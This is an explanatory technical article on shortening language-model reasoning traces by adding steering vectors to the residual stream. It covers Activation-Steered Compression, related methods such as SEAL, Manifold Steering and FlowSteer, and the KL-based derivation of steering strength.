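# Activation-Steered Compression: shortening a model's chain of thought with a steering vector

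## Why shorten a model's reasoning, and what a steering vector is

Activation-Steered Compression (ASC) shortens a language model's step-by-step reasoning by adding one fixed vector to its internal activations while it generates text. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) reported in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* that ASC cut reasoning length by up to 67.43% on two sets of math questions while maintaining accuracy. In a version reworked for Findings of ACL 2026, Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues (2026) learned the vector by optimization and reported cuts of up to 69.4% across five benchmarks.

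A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a language model writes before its final answer. On a word problem, the model might restate the quantities, set up an equation, solve it and recheck the arithmetic. Writing out the steps raises accuracy on multi-step problems, and since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models, called reasoning models, to do so at length before answering. Other reasoning models include DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's QwQ and Qwen3. Anyone can read their traces, which a marker separates from the answer.

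A model reads and writes in tokens, each a word or part of one. It writes one token at a time, and each takes a full pass through the network, so a user waiting for a 4,000-token reasoning trace waits for 4,000 passes. Later tokens also take more computation than early ones, because the model uses all the previous tokens to produce each new one. Azizi and colleagues report that on an Nvidia A100 chip, halving a sequence from 8,000 tokens to 4,000 cuts the waiting time by about 40% and the energy by about 35%.

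### Overthinking

Some of that length does not improve the answer. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) calls this overthinking. In its plainest example, QwQ-32B-Preview was asked for the sum of 2 and 3 and wrote 901 tokens containing 13 separate solutions. The first reached 5 within 39 tokens. Later ones counted objects, checked the sum by subtraction, and converted the numbers to binary and to Roman numerals. On average, the reasoning models used 1,953% more tokens on this question than conventional models did, or roughly twenty times as many.

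Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on real test sets. They split responses from QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 into solutions, defined as any stretch that states an answer. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct solution, the first solution was already correct, and it generally took up less than 60% of the tokens. Repeated solutions were more common on easy questions than on hard ones. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style problems, QwQ averaged 3.7 solutions at the two easiest levels and 3.0 at the two hardest.

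However, long traces go with higher scores. On MATH500, QwQ scored 93.0% with about 2,400 tokens a problem, while Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, a conventional model, scored 75.4% with about 550. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, QwQ used three and a half times as many tokens as Llama and scored about two points higher. The two models differ in many ways besides output length, so these gaps are only a rough guide to how much reasoning improves accuracy.

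The 92% figure counts repetition but leaves out a worse case, in which the model reaches the right answer and then abandons it. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) separate the two in *Thinking Past the Answer*. They cut a finished trace after every line, append a fixed sentence that forces an answer from the partial trace, and note the first point where the forced answer is correct. Everything after that point is verbose overthinking, which is wasteful but harmless, if the final answer is also correct, and harmful overthinking if the final answer is wrong.

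On AIME 2025, a US mathematics competition, 58.3% of Qwen3's final answers were correct. Stopping each trace at the first point where its answer was correct would have raised this to 91.7% and cut the reasoning from 373 lines to about 30. No deployed system can do this, because finding that point requires knowing the correct answer. The 91.7% may also be too high, because a trace with hundreds of possible stopping points could reach the right answer at one of them by luck. Caldarella and colleagues reply that luck should matter most on multiple-choice questions, yet in their tests on questions with images, harmful overthinking was less common on those (11%) than on free-form questions (24%).

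In *The Halt Vector*, Jayabahu and Adeleke (2026) measured the excess for one model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model that DeepSeek trained on R1's outputs. They tracked an estimate of the model's confidence in its answer as the trace grew. Confidence levelled off at a median of about 1,650 tokens, but the same traces ran to a median of about 3,700, or 2.24 times as long. These figures exclude the 13% of traces in which confidence did not level off before the 16,000-token limit. The reasoning before the levelling-off point did improve accuracy. On AMC problems, from another US competition, the model was right 86% of the time when forced to answer at that point, against 16% with no reasoning.

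The later reasoning did more harm than good. Compared with stopping at the best point, chosen in hindsight, it changed a correct answer to a wrong one on 21.0% of problems and a wrong answer to a correct one on 5.1%. As a result, the model's accuracy on those problems was 66.4%, rather than the 82.3% that stopping at the best point would have given.

### What the later reasoning is worth

These figures suggest a simple remedy, which is to stop when the answer settles. Vitenko (2026) tested the drawbacks of doing so in *VERS*, which also presents a steering method for shortening reasoning, with a vector made from edited text descriptions of a model's activations. Vitenko ran the stopping test with Qwen3-1.7B on 387 questions, nearly all from GSM8K, in a mix balanced by how often the model had solved them before. At each paragraph break, a short addition to the text made the model give a trial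 answer. The answer counted as settled once four trial answers in a row agreed, right or wrong, which took a median of about 540 tokens. The model then continued from exactly that text in several ways, twice for each question.

| What happens once the answer has settled | Accuracy | Further reasoning tokens | Change against reasoning on, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The settled answer is final | 39.5% | 0 | −13.7 (−17.8 to −9.6) |
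| The trace closes and the model writes its answer | 49.4% | 0 | −3.9 (−7.3 to −0.5) |
| The model reasons on as usual | 53.2% | 2,388 | – |
| The model reasons on with the VERS vector | 53.0% | 588 | −0.3 (−3.2 to +2.7) |
| The model reasons on with a difference-of-means vector | 54.5% | 1,468 | +1.3 (−1.3 to +3.8) |

Returning the settled answer immediately lost 13.7 points. Closing the trace at that point lost less, 3.9 points, probably because the model could still work through some steps while writing out its answer. The loss from closing the trace was largest, 7.1 points, on questions whose settled answer was wrong.

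Later reasoning spoils far more answers than it corrects in Jayabahu and Adeleke's study, while in Vitenko's it corrects more than it spoils. These results can both be true because the studies use different models and questions and, more importantly, different stopping points. Jayabahu and Adeleke compare the full trace with a moment picked in hindsight, when 82.3% of answers are right, so further reasoning has few wrong answers to correct and many right ones to spoil. Vitenko's rule relies only on agreement between trial answers, and just 39.5% of the answers it accepts are right. A small model can repeat the same wrong answer four times, which leaves many errors for further reasoning to correct.

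Caldarella and colleagues found both effects in a single group of models, which reason about images. Perfect stopping would have raised their accuracy by nearly ten points on average, which is the most that stopping early could gain. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.3% under a simple rule that a running system could follow, which stopped the reasoning once the forced answer had stayed the same for five lines. It fell to 63.2% when the rule required only two lines.

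So some of the excess is useful, but it is hard to tell which part. Vitenko also forced answers before and after passages of doubt (which open with words such as "Wait" or "But") in 1,000 traces on MATH problems. Only 1.8% of the passages turned a wrong answer into a right one. Another 41% left a right answer unchanged, and most of the rest began and ended with a wrong answer. A method that removes every check would also remove the few useful ones.

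The last two rows of the table give the best evidence for steering in this test. With a vector added, the model kept reasoning after its answer had settled, but it used 38% to 75% fewer tokens doing so and showed no clear loss. The intervals are too wide to rule out a loss of one to three points.

### Other ways to shorten reasoning

Steering is one of several ways to shorten reasoning. The most direct is to retrain the model by reinforcement learning with a length penalty, so that shorter correct traces earn higher rewards. Jayabahu and Adeleke got only a 5.9% cut on AMC problems from a simple penalty, mostly from the longest traces, though they acknowledge that well-tuned published versions do much better. Chen and colleagues instead trained QwQ on its own trimmed responses, which cut its output on MATH500 by 48.6% at about the same accuracy. Prompting for brevity needs no training. A prompt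 called Chain of Draft, for example, limits each step to five words, but reasoning models do not reliably stay within such limits. Early-stopping methods end the trace when they detect some signal. DEER, for instance, generates a short trial answer at each "Wait" and stops if the model's confidence in it exceeds 0.95. A cruder method, NoWait, bans words that introduce a check, such as "Wait" and "Hmm". In one of Vitenko's examples, a ban of this kind removed every English expression of doubt, but the model continued checking its answer in Chinese.

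### Steering vectors

A steering vector acts inside the model, on what researchers call the residual stream. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, is a stack of layers. For each token it carries a vector up through the stack, a list of 1,600 numbers in the older model GPT-2-XL and 2,048 in Qwen3-1.7B. Each layer reads this vector, computes something from it, and adds the result back in. After the last layer the model turns the sum into probabilities for the next token. The residual stream is this running sum. Since the layers pass information along by addition, whoever runs the model can add a vector too, and every later layer will compute with the altered sum:

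$$h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$$

Here $h$ is the residual stream at one layer, $v$ is the steering vector, and $\gamma$ is the steering strength, a number that scales $v$. Steering does not change the model's weights.

Researchers had earlier used similar vector arithmetic on words and in image generators, where adding a suitable vector puts a smile on a face. Early steering vectors for language models each required a separate, slow numerical search. In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) introduced activation addition, which replaces the search with a subtraction. They ran the model on the prompts "Love" and "Hate", recorded the residual stream at one layer each time, and subtracted the "Hate" recording from the "Love" recording. When they added the difference, the model continued the prompt "I hate you because" with a declaration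 of love instead of an insult. A similar vector for weddings, added to GPT-2-XL at the best layer, raised the share of completions containing wedding words from about 2% to more than 90%.

A vector from a single pair of prompts also picks up whatever else happens to differ between the two. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, reduced this noise by averaging over hundreds of pairs. Both members of a pair contained the same multiple-choice question. One ended with the answer letter that showed a certain behaviour, such as refusing a request, and the other ended with the opposite letter. With $a_i^{+}$ and $a_i^{-}$ for the activations at those letters in pair $i$, and $N$ pairs, the vector is

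$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(a_i^{+} - a_i^{-}\right)$$

This is a difference of means, the average activation of one set of examples minus that of the other. Activation addition changed only the start of the text, but Panickssery and colleagues added their vector at every token after the user's prompt. The effect varied with the behaviour in multiple-choice tests on the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat. The vector for corrigibility (accepting correction or changes from humans) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83. The vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) slightly lowered the average probability of its matching answer, from 0.63 to 0.60, instead of raising it.

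Between those two papers, also in 2023, Andy Zou and co-authors published a broader set of techniques for finding and controlling concepts such as honesty inside a model. They called these techniques representation engineering, a name that has since merged with activation engineering. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) treats the two as the same thing, with steering vectors as one family of methods within it.

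Most of this early work steered a model's topics, tone or attitudes. ASC uses the same method to control length, with a vector that in its first version is the average difference between concise and verbose solutions to the same problems. Azizi and colleagues write that, to their knowledge, no earlier steering work had targeted token counts, though they compare ASC with SEAL, a slightly older method that steers a model away from reflection and changes of approach, and call it the closest work to theirs. They also describe ASC as equally suited to open and closed models, but this is true only for whoever operates the model, because a customer using a text interface can't change the residual stream.

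## Building the vector and adding it during generation

Building the 2025 version of the ASC vector requires a few dozen questions, a long and a short solution to each, and one pass of the model over each solution. The vector is the difference between the mean activations for the long and short solutions, so it captures any average difference between the two sets, which may include more than length.

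### From paired solutions to a vector

Azizi and colleagues draw 50 questions at random from MATH500 or GSM8K, whichever dataset they plan to steer on. The number is 50 in the paper's text and in the abstract on its NeurIPS 2025 listing, but 100 in the abstract on its July 2025 preprint listing.

Activation-Steered Compression uses two solutions to each question. The verbose one is the model's own chain of thought. The concise one comes from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, prompted to reason in mathematical notation with as little English as possible. In the paper's example, the task is to add three quadratic polynomials. The model's own solution is 603 tokens long. It adds the coefficients one power of x at a time, then repeats all three sums as a double-check. GPT-4o's solution is 251 tokens long and gives the same three sums under short headings, without repeating them.

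They then feed the question and one of its solutions into the model they want to steer, and do the same with the other solution. The model only reads at this stage. At one chosen layer, they record the residual stream at the last token. Since the model draws on all the earlier tokens at each new one, this activation can reflect the whole question and solution. The steering vector is the average of concise minus verbose:

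$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\text{last}}(q_i, s_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} h_{\text{last}}(q_i, l_i)$$

Here $q_i$ is a question, $s_i$ is its short solution, $l_i$ is its long solution, and $N$ is the number of questions. $h_{\text{last}}$ is the residual stream at the chosen layer, at the last token of the question followed by the solution.

Suppose the residual stream had only three numbers and there were two questions. The concise solutions give (2, 0, 1) and (4, 1, 1), and the verbose ones give (1, 2, 1) and (1, 3, 1). The averages are (3, 0.5, 1) and (1, 2.5, 1), and their difference is v = (2, −2, 0). The third number is the same for both kinds of solution, so its entry in v is 0. Pairing the solutions by question likewise cancels anything the question contributes equally to both activations.

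### Adding it at every step

While the model answers a new question, ASC applies the addition $h \leftarrow h + \gamma v$ at the same layer for every generated token. With γ = 0.275, the strength that Azizi and colleagues use for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the toy vector adds (0.55, −0.55, 0), so an activation of (1, 2, 1) becomes (1.55, 1.45, 1). The additions continue until the model ends its output, so they also affect the final answer after the reasoning. Each token has its own residual stream, so the additions do not accumulate within a stream, but later tokens draw on the altered activations of earlier ones through attention, the part of a transformer that passes information between tokens.

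ASC computes the vector from activations at the ends of finished solutions, but adds it while the model is still writing one. This construction doesn't guarantee that the difference between having written tersely and having written at length will make the model write tersely from then on, but experiments show that it does.

The effect is also partial. In one of the paper's examples, QwQ-32B is asked to find two consecutive even integers whose product is 288. Its trace and answer take 1,761 tokens without steering and 788 with it. The steered response still rechecks the product after "But wait" and then tries a second method after "Alternatively", although Azizi and colleagues describe steered responses as free of such interjections.

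### Is there one direction for brevity?

Azizi and colleagues conclude that brevity corresponds to largely the same direction across reasoning tasks. Part of their evidence is a t-SNE plot, which maps high-dimensional points to two dimensions so that near neighbours stay close together. For two models and both datasets, the activations from concise and verbose solutions form separate groups.

Separating two classes of activations well is only weak evidence that a direction controls the model's behavior. Jayabahu and Adeleke compared two vectors in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. Their "halt vector" contrasts activations from after the model settles on its answer with those from before, and their "value axis" comes from a guessing game. The value axis separated its two classes slightly better than the halt vector, but steering along it barely changed the length of the reasoning. They also tried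 contrasting correct with incorrect reasoning. Those classes separated almost perfectly, but did so equally well at every layer, including the lowest, so Jayabahu and Adeleke discarded the contrast as a product of surface features of the text. ASC's two groups could also differ partly in surface features, since one is full of symbols and the other is full of English.

A better test is whether a vector from one dataset works on the other. Azizi and colleagues built separate vectors from MATH500 and GSM8K for the 7B Qwen model. The cosine similarity between them was 0.92, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Two random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions would score close to 0. Swapping the vectors cost little:

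| Test questions | Vector from the same dataset | Vector from the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 1,543 tokens, 89.0% correct | 1,631 tokens, 88.8% correct |
| GSM8K | 536 tokens, 88.6% correct | 611 tokens, 88.4% correct |

Without steering, the model used 3,984 and 1,080 tokens. MATH500 is a test set, and Azizi and colleagues do not state whether they excluded the 50 questions used to build the MATH500 vector when they scored the model. But the GSM8K vector was built without any MATH500 questions and did nearly as well on that test set, so any overlap can explain very little of the MATH500 result.

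It is less clear how far the shared direction extends, because both datasets are mathematics. In both, GPT-4o wrote the concise solutions and the model itself wrote the verbose ones, so the concise and verbose solutions differ in author, layout and the balance of symbols to English as well as in length. Any of these differences would appear in both vectors and raise their similarity. Azizi and colleagues do not test this, and it is an inference from the design. One way to test it would be to have a single model write both solutions in the same style, so that only the length differed.

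Vitenko's experiments suggest that more than one direction can shorten reasoning. On 150 questions, nearly all from GSM8K, Vitenko steered Qwen3-1.7B at every paragraph break, once with the VERS vector and once with a difference-of-means vector. Each removed about 90% of the paragraphs that opened with an expression of doubt, but the VERS vector shortened the median trace by 55% and the difference-of-means vector by 27%. The direction still matters, because random vectors at the strength Vitenko chose for VERS made answers to MATH500 questions 5% to 8% longer.

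### The choice of layer

Azizi and colleagues tested different layers and chose layer 21 for their 7B and 8B models and layer 57 for QwQ-32B. They reason that the relevant concepts have not yet formed in early layers, and that little computation remains to act on a change made at the last layers. They describe their choice as a middle range, although layer 57 is near the end of QwQ-32B's 64 layers.

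Jayabahu and Adeleke measured this trade-off on the same 7B model, which has 28 layers. They added the halt vector at layer 6, 12, 18 or 24 while the model worked on 64 problems, and varied its strength from −50% to +50% of the average activation size. Without steering, the model solved 72% of the problems.

| Layer | Correlation between strength and length | Accuracy at +10% |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | −0.63 | 14% |
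| 18 | −0.82 | 56% |
| 24 | −0.24 | 72% |

A correlation near −1 means that more steering reliably gives shorter reasoning. Layer 18 offered the best control over length, with traces 31% shorter at +10%, but accuracy fell by 16 points. Steering at layer 24 didn't reduce accuracy but had little effect. ASC uses layer 21, midway between them, which is a plausible compromise, but the halt vector is a different vector and may work best at another layer. Vitenko tried layers 18 to 30 of a 36-layer Qwen3 model with the VERS vector and found that layer 18 was too weak and layers 22 to 30 were about equally good.

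### Which examples, and which tokens

ASC compares whole solutions. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, instead compare steps within the model's own traces, so both sides have the same author. They generate traces for 1,000 MATH training problems and split them at blank lines. A step that begins with "Alternatively" or mentions another approach counts as a transition. One that begins with "Wait" or contains a phrase such as "make sure" counts as reflection. Everything else is execution, the ordinary work of solving the problem. The vector is the average activation for execution steps minus the average for the other two kinds, which Chen and colleagues record at the blank-line tokens:

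$$S = \bar{H}_{E} - \bar{H}_{RT}$$

SEAL adds this vector only at blank lines, where the model is about to begin a new step. It therefore affects whether the model checks its work or changes course, while ASC also affects the wording within each step. ASC needs no labelled steps, which Azizi and colleagues consider an advantage. SEAL labels steps automatically with a fixed list of keywords, although they describe its labelling as manual.

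Chen and colleagues also tested SEAL's transfer more widely than ASC's swap between two math datasets, by applying a vector built from MATH problems to LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems. The 7B Qwen model used 13% fewer tokens, and its accuracy rose from 44.5% to 51.7%. A vector built from programming problems did slightly worse, with 49.0% accuracy and about the same number of tokens. So a vector built from math problems can help on other kinds of problems, at least when it is based on the contrast between checking and carrying on. The token reduction was smaller than on math, where the same vector cut tokens by 21% on MATH500 and 29% on GSM8K.

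However, keywords don't reliably show what the model is doing. In *Reliable Control-Point Selection for Steering Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhuang, Yoo and colleagues (2026) took 541 points where keywords had marked a reflection or transition, and had the model continue from each point ten times. On average, it reflected or changed course again in about one continuation in six, and they classified 93.3% of the points as unstable. Many of the activations in SEAL's reflection average therefore come from moments when the model could have continued without reflecting.

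To fix this, Zhuang and colleagues kept only the points where the behaviour recurred in at least eight of ten continuations. They also removed the four directions that best distinguished one question from another. With both changes, a 1.5B model's accuracy on MATH500 rose from 73.4% with SEAL's vector to 78.4%, and its average response fell from 1,103 to 1,008 words. They capped every response at 4,096 tokens, so some of the accuracy gain may come from traces that now finished within the limit. ASC avoids unstable points by comparing complete solutions, but its vector then also includes everything else that differs between them.

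The halt vector contrasts late reasoning with early reasoning in the same trace, which keeps the author, question and writing style the same. In traces that end in a correct answer, Jayabahu and Adeleke find the point where the model's probability for the first token of that answer reaches 0.9 and stays there. They average the activations after this point and subtract the average of those before it. As they note, it is unsurprising that pushing a model towards late reasoning makes it stop. This effect does not show whether the model should stop at that point.

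They also removed the need to add the vector at run time by training the lower layers on 24 problems to produce the steered activations themselves. This shortened the reasoning by 20% to 24% on five test sets and kept accuracy within about three points of the original model's. An earlier attempt rewarded the model only for moving along the halt vector, and its strongest version made the reasoning 43% longer. The rest of the activation had drifted, and the later layers depended on it. A steering method therefore has to move the activation in the desired direction without changing much else.

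### The shape of the shift

A difference of means includes sampling noise and irrelevant differences between the examples. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Models via Manifold Steering*, try to remove them. Their starting direction $r$ points from concise to redundant reasoning. Rather than adding a fixed vector, they subtract from each activation part of its own component along that direction:

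$$h' = h - \alpha\, r r^{\top} h$$

The change is larger for activations with a larger component along $r$. At α = 1 that component disappears, and above 1 it reverses. With the unrefined direction, the 7B Qwen model's output on MATH500 at first got shorter as α rose. Beyond α = 1.5 it grew again, almost to its unsteered length, and one response consisted of a 1 followed by a string of zeros.

Huang and colleagues blame the part of $r$ that lies outside the space where the activations mostly vary. They find that space with principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much the data spread along them. The top ten directions account for more than 70% of the variation. If the columns of $U$ are the leading directions, Manifold Steering replaces $r$ with its projection onto them, rescaled to length 1:

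$$r_{M} = \frac{U U^{\top} r}{\lVert U U^{\top} r \rVert}$$

On MATH500, the refined direction reduced the 7B model's average output from 3,824 tokens to 2,239, while SEAL reduced it to 2,651. Both methods kept accuracy within a point of the unsteered model's. On programming problems and graduate-level science questions, the refined direction reduced output by 12% to 27%.

The projection cannot remove irrelevant differences within the space it retains, and the choice of examples makes such differences likely. The redundant examples come from questions where all five of the model's attempts ran past 16,000 tokens, with each trace cut off at a "wait". The concise examples come from questions that the model always finished within 1,000 tokens, and their activations come from the prompt alone, before any reasoning. The two sets differ in difficulty and position as well as style. ASC at least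 uses the same question for both examples in a pair.

All these methods move activations along a single line. Li, Bergner and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Large Reasoning Models towards Concise Reasoning via Flow Matching*, object that adding one vector can align the average of the verbose activations with that of the concise ones but leaves their spread and shape unchanged. Their method, FlowSteer, learns a map that can move each activation differently. During training it takes a verbose activation $x_0$ and a concise one $x_1$, and picks a point on the straight line between them:

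$$x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,x_1, \qquad 0 \le t \le 1$$

A small neural network takes $x_t$ and $t$ as input and learns to predict the velocity $x_1 - x_0$. Lines from many pairs pass through the same regions, so the network learns the average velocity at each point, and the paths it predicts can bend. During generation, FlowSteer starts from the model's current activation and follows the predicted velocities from $t = 0$ to $t = 1$.

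A few activations are far larger than the rest, and with standard scaling or a standard loss, the steered model produced gibberish and scored close to zero. Where the verbose and concise activations overlap, the predicted velocities are too small to move an activation much, so Li and colleagues add an extra push towards the concise side.

They compared FlowSteer with SEAL at the same layer and tokens and with the same training data, so only the shape of the shift differed. After steering, FlowSteer's activations were on average 5.4 times closer to the concise ones than SEAL's, on MATH training problems. The averages over five benchmarks show a smaller advantage:

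| Model | No steering | SEAL | FlowSteer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.2%, 6,936 tokens | 56.5%, 5,341 tokens | 58.0%, 5,083 tokens |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 68.5%, 5,327 tokens | 73.1%, 4,605 tokens | 74.5%, 4,181 tokens |
| QwQ-32B | 81.4%, 5,446 tokens | 82.4%, 5,072 tokens | 87.1%, 4,922 tokens |

SEAL's uniform shift achieves 63% to 86% of FlowSteer's token saving. FlowSteer is more accurate than SEAL on QwQ-32B only because of two small competition sets, where it solved eight more problems in a single run. On MATH500, it scored 1.8 points lower than SEAL with the same model. FlowSteer also adds computation, so QwQ-32B took slightly longer per answer with FlowSteer (190 seconds) than with SEAL (185 seconds), despite generating fewer tokens. Li and colleagues did not test FlowSteer against ASC.

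### Learning the vector

In the version published in Findings of ACL 2026, Azizi and colleagues still add a single vector, but they learn it with a new procedure, Contrastive Energy-Based Steering (CES), which uses 100 verbose–concise pairs. Optimizing the vector lets them adjust it according to what the model does when the vector is added, whereas a difference of means only describes how activations differ when the model reads verbose and concise text.

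CES optimizes what Azizi and colleagues call a length-normalized contrastive energy objective. In machine learning, an energy is a score that is low for outputs to which a model assigns higher probability. A contrastive objective of this kind selects for vectors that give the concise solution a lower energy than the verbose one. A model's total log-probability for a text is a sum over its tokens, so a short text tends to score as more probable simply because it has fewer terms. Length normalization removes that advantage by scoring per token.

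The optimization also limits how far the vector may shift the model's next-token predictions. This limit is called a KL trust region. The 2025 version used a similar limit only to set γ after the vector was complete. CES uses it to constrain the vector itself, so the procedure can reject a direction that shortens reasoning but disrupts the model's other behaviour.

The vector now requires training, which the 2025 version avoided. Training alone does not remove the ambiguity in the examples. If the concise solutions still differ from the verbose ones in author and style, the objective will reward a vector for reproducing those differences as well as brevity.

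## Choosing how strongly to steer

The steering strength γ sets how far each addition moves the residual stream. If γ is too small, the model reasons at about its usual length. If γ is too large, the later layers receive activations unlike those they handled in training, and the text becomes incoherent.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Steer2Edit*, measured this trade-off for a different behaviour, refusing harmful requests. They steered Llama-2-70B-Chat towards refusal and also tested its accuracy on three ordinary sets of questions:

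| Steering strength | Harmful requests refused | Accuracy on ordinary questions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 66.6% | 51.8% |
| 0.5 | 74.3% | 50.4% |
| 1.0 | 78.9% | 48.1% |
| 1.5 | 79.4% | 37.9% |
| 2.0 | 57.7% | 23.0% |

Steering at a strength of 1.0 raised the refusal rate by 12 points and lowered accuracy by about 4. Increasing the strength to 1.5 raised refusals by another half a point and lowered accuracy by another 10. At 2.0, even the refusal rate fell below its starting level.

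Length alone can't show when steering has gone too far, because a broken model may write very little. Sun and colleagues' own method uses steering vectors to edit a model's weights. One faulty variant cut Qwen3-4B-Thinking's average reasoning to 21 tokens, and only 0.13% of its answers were correct. Another variant broke the model but produced long reasoning, averaging 22,476 tokens with 17.6% of answers correct.

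Azizi and colleagues calculate the steering strength, γ, from a limit on how much steering may change the model's next-token predictions. The usual method is to try several strengths and compare the results, which requires generating a full set of answers for each one.

### From a KL limit to a strength

Their measure of change is the KL divergence. If $p_i$ is the probability of token $i$ before steering and $\tilde p_i$ its probability afterwards, then

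$$\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\tilde p) = \sum_i p_i \ln\frac{p_i}{\tilde p_i}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical. Azizi and colleagues set a tight budget of ε = 0.001. By Pinsker's inequality, no token's probability can move by more than about 2.2 percentage points within this budget. For example, if two tokens each had a probability of 50%, they could move to about 52.2% and 47.8%.

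The derivation starts with the logits, the scores that a model gives to all possible next tokens before it converts them into probabilities. Steering changes the logits from $z$ to $\tilde z$, and the change has two parts:

$$\tilde z - z = \gamma W v + r(\gamma)$$

The matrix $W$, called the Jacobian, holds the rate at which each logit changes with each number in the activation. If those rates stayed constant, the logits would change by exactly $\gamma Wv$. This change has length $\gamma a$, where $a = \lVert Wv \rVert$ measures how sensitive the logits are to a push along $v$.

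The rates change as the activation moves, and $L$ is an upper limit on how quickly they change, so it measures curvature. The remainder $r(\gamma)$ has a length of at most $L\gamma^2/2$. Similarly, a car that starts at speed $a$ and accelerates by at most $L$ travels at most $\gamma a + L\gamma^2/2$ in time $\gamma$.

The next step converts a change in logits into a KL divergence. When the logits move, the KL divergence starts at zero and grows with the square of the distance, at a rate that depends on the probabilities. In the worst case, that rate gives

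$$\mathrm{KL} \le \tfrac14 \lVert \tilde z - z \rVert^2$$

Putting in the largest possible change in the logits produces the full bound:

$$\mathrm{KL} \le \tfrac14 a^2\gamma^2 + \tfrac14 La\gamma^3 + \tfrac1{16}L^2\gamma^4$$

To find the largest γ within the budget, Azizi and colleagues drop the last term, set the rest equal to ε, and write $x$ for $L\gamma/a$. This leaves a cubic equation with one positive solution:

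$$x^3 + x^2 = \frac{4\varepsilon L^2}{a^4}, \qquad \gamma_{\text{raw}} = \frac{a}{L}\,x$$

Since the dropped term is positive, $\gamma_{\text{raw}}$ comes out slightly too large. They correct for this with a safety factor:

$$\gamma_{\max} = \max\left\{0,\ \left(1 - \frac{L\gamma_{\text{raw}}}{4a}\right)\gamma_{\text{raw}}\right\}$$

Activation-Steered Compression estimates $a$ and $L$ from 50 activations in the calibration set. The estimate of $a$ is the median rate at which the logits change along $v$, and the estimate of $L$ is the 95th percentile of how fast that rate itself changes. Computing both takes a few seconds, even on large models.

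### A worked example

Suppose a = 0.2, L = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. The right-hand side of the cubic is 4 × 0.001 × 0.01 / 0.0016 = 0.025, which gives x ≈ 0.148 and γ_raw ≈ 0.295. The safety factor is about 0.963, so γ_max ≈ 0.284.

There is a simpler way to reach the limit. The full bound is a perfect square, $\tfrac14(\gamma a + L\gamma^2/2)^2$, so nothing needs to be dropped. Setting it equal to ε and taking the square root leaves a quadratic:

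$$\gamma a + \frac{L\gamma^2}{2} = 2\sqrt{\varepsilon}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{-a + \sqrt{a^2 + 4L\sqrt{\varepsilon}}}{L}$$

With the same numbers, the exact limit is γ ≈ 0.2945. The uncorrected γ_raw (0.2952) is just above this limit, and the corrected γ_max is about 3.5% below it.

That difference is harmless, but it grows with the curvature. Once $x$ reaches 4, the safety factor is zero, so the rule sets the steering strength to zero. In this example that happens at L ≈ 5.7, where the quadratic still allows γ ≈ 0.118. Azizi and colleagues write that $x$ stays below 4 in all practical cases, but they don't report the values of $a$ and $L$ for their models.

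### What the limit guarantees

The budget applies to a single next-token prediction, and a trace contains thousands. The KL divergence between two distributions over whole traces is the sum of the expected divergences at each token, so 0.001 per token adds up to 4 over 4,000 tokens. With a divergence of 4, a kind of trace that the model always writes without steering could appear only 2% of the time with steering. ASC has to allow changes this large, because a limit that kept whole traces close to the originals would also keep them long. But a limit this loose can't guarantee accuracy, which isn't part of the formula.

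The guarantee is incomplete even for a single prediction, because the proof considers a push to only one token's activation. During generation, the current prediction also depends on earlier tokens whose activations ASC has already pushed.

Using a median for $a$ leaves another gap, because about half of the calibration activations are more sensitive than the estimate. In the worked example, if one activation had a = 0.4 instead of 0.2, the bound at γ = 0.284 would be about 0.0035, three and a half times the budget. The estimate of $L$ is also too low for 5% of the curvature measurements. All the measurements were taken at the starting point of each push, but the proof requires a limit along the whole push.

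The proof also assumes that $v$ has length 1, but the formula for building the vector does not rescale it. This makes no difference if the estimates of $a$ and $L$ use the same vector that ASC adds, because a longer vector would raise both and lower γ to match. But if the calculation uses a unit vector and generation uses the original, the push will be the wrong size. For the toy vector (2, −2, 0) from the previous section, which has a length of about 2.8, it would be 2.8 times as large as intended. Azizi and colleagues do not say whether they used the same vector for both.

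Any of these gaps could make steering stronger than the budget allows. The quarter-square bound can make it weaker than necessary, because it assumes the worst case and can greatly overstate the KL divergence. Suppose steering moves each of 100,000 logits up or down by 0.01. The squared length of the change is 10, so the bound is 2.5, or 2,500 times the budget. But such small changes barely affect the probabilities, and the actual KL divergence is at most 0.00005, a twentieth of the budget. The rule would therefore forbid a push that is well within the budget. So the mathematics alone can't establish whether the calculated γ will be too strong or too weak for a given model.

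### The strengths that ASC uses

Azizi and colleagues report γ = 0.275 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, 0.46 for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and 0.50 for QwQ-32B. They list one value per model, although they build a separate vector for each dataset and both $a$ and $L$ depend on the vector.

The researchers checked the first calculated value, 0.275, by running the 7B model on MATH500 at a dozen strengths from 0 to 0.5. At low strengths, the reasoning became much shorter with little effect on accuracy. Past a certain point, it kept getting shorter but accuracy dropped sharply, and the loss was large by 0.5. They report that 0.275 is close to the point where accuracy starts to fall, and take this as support for the theory.

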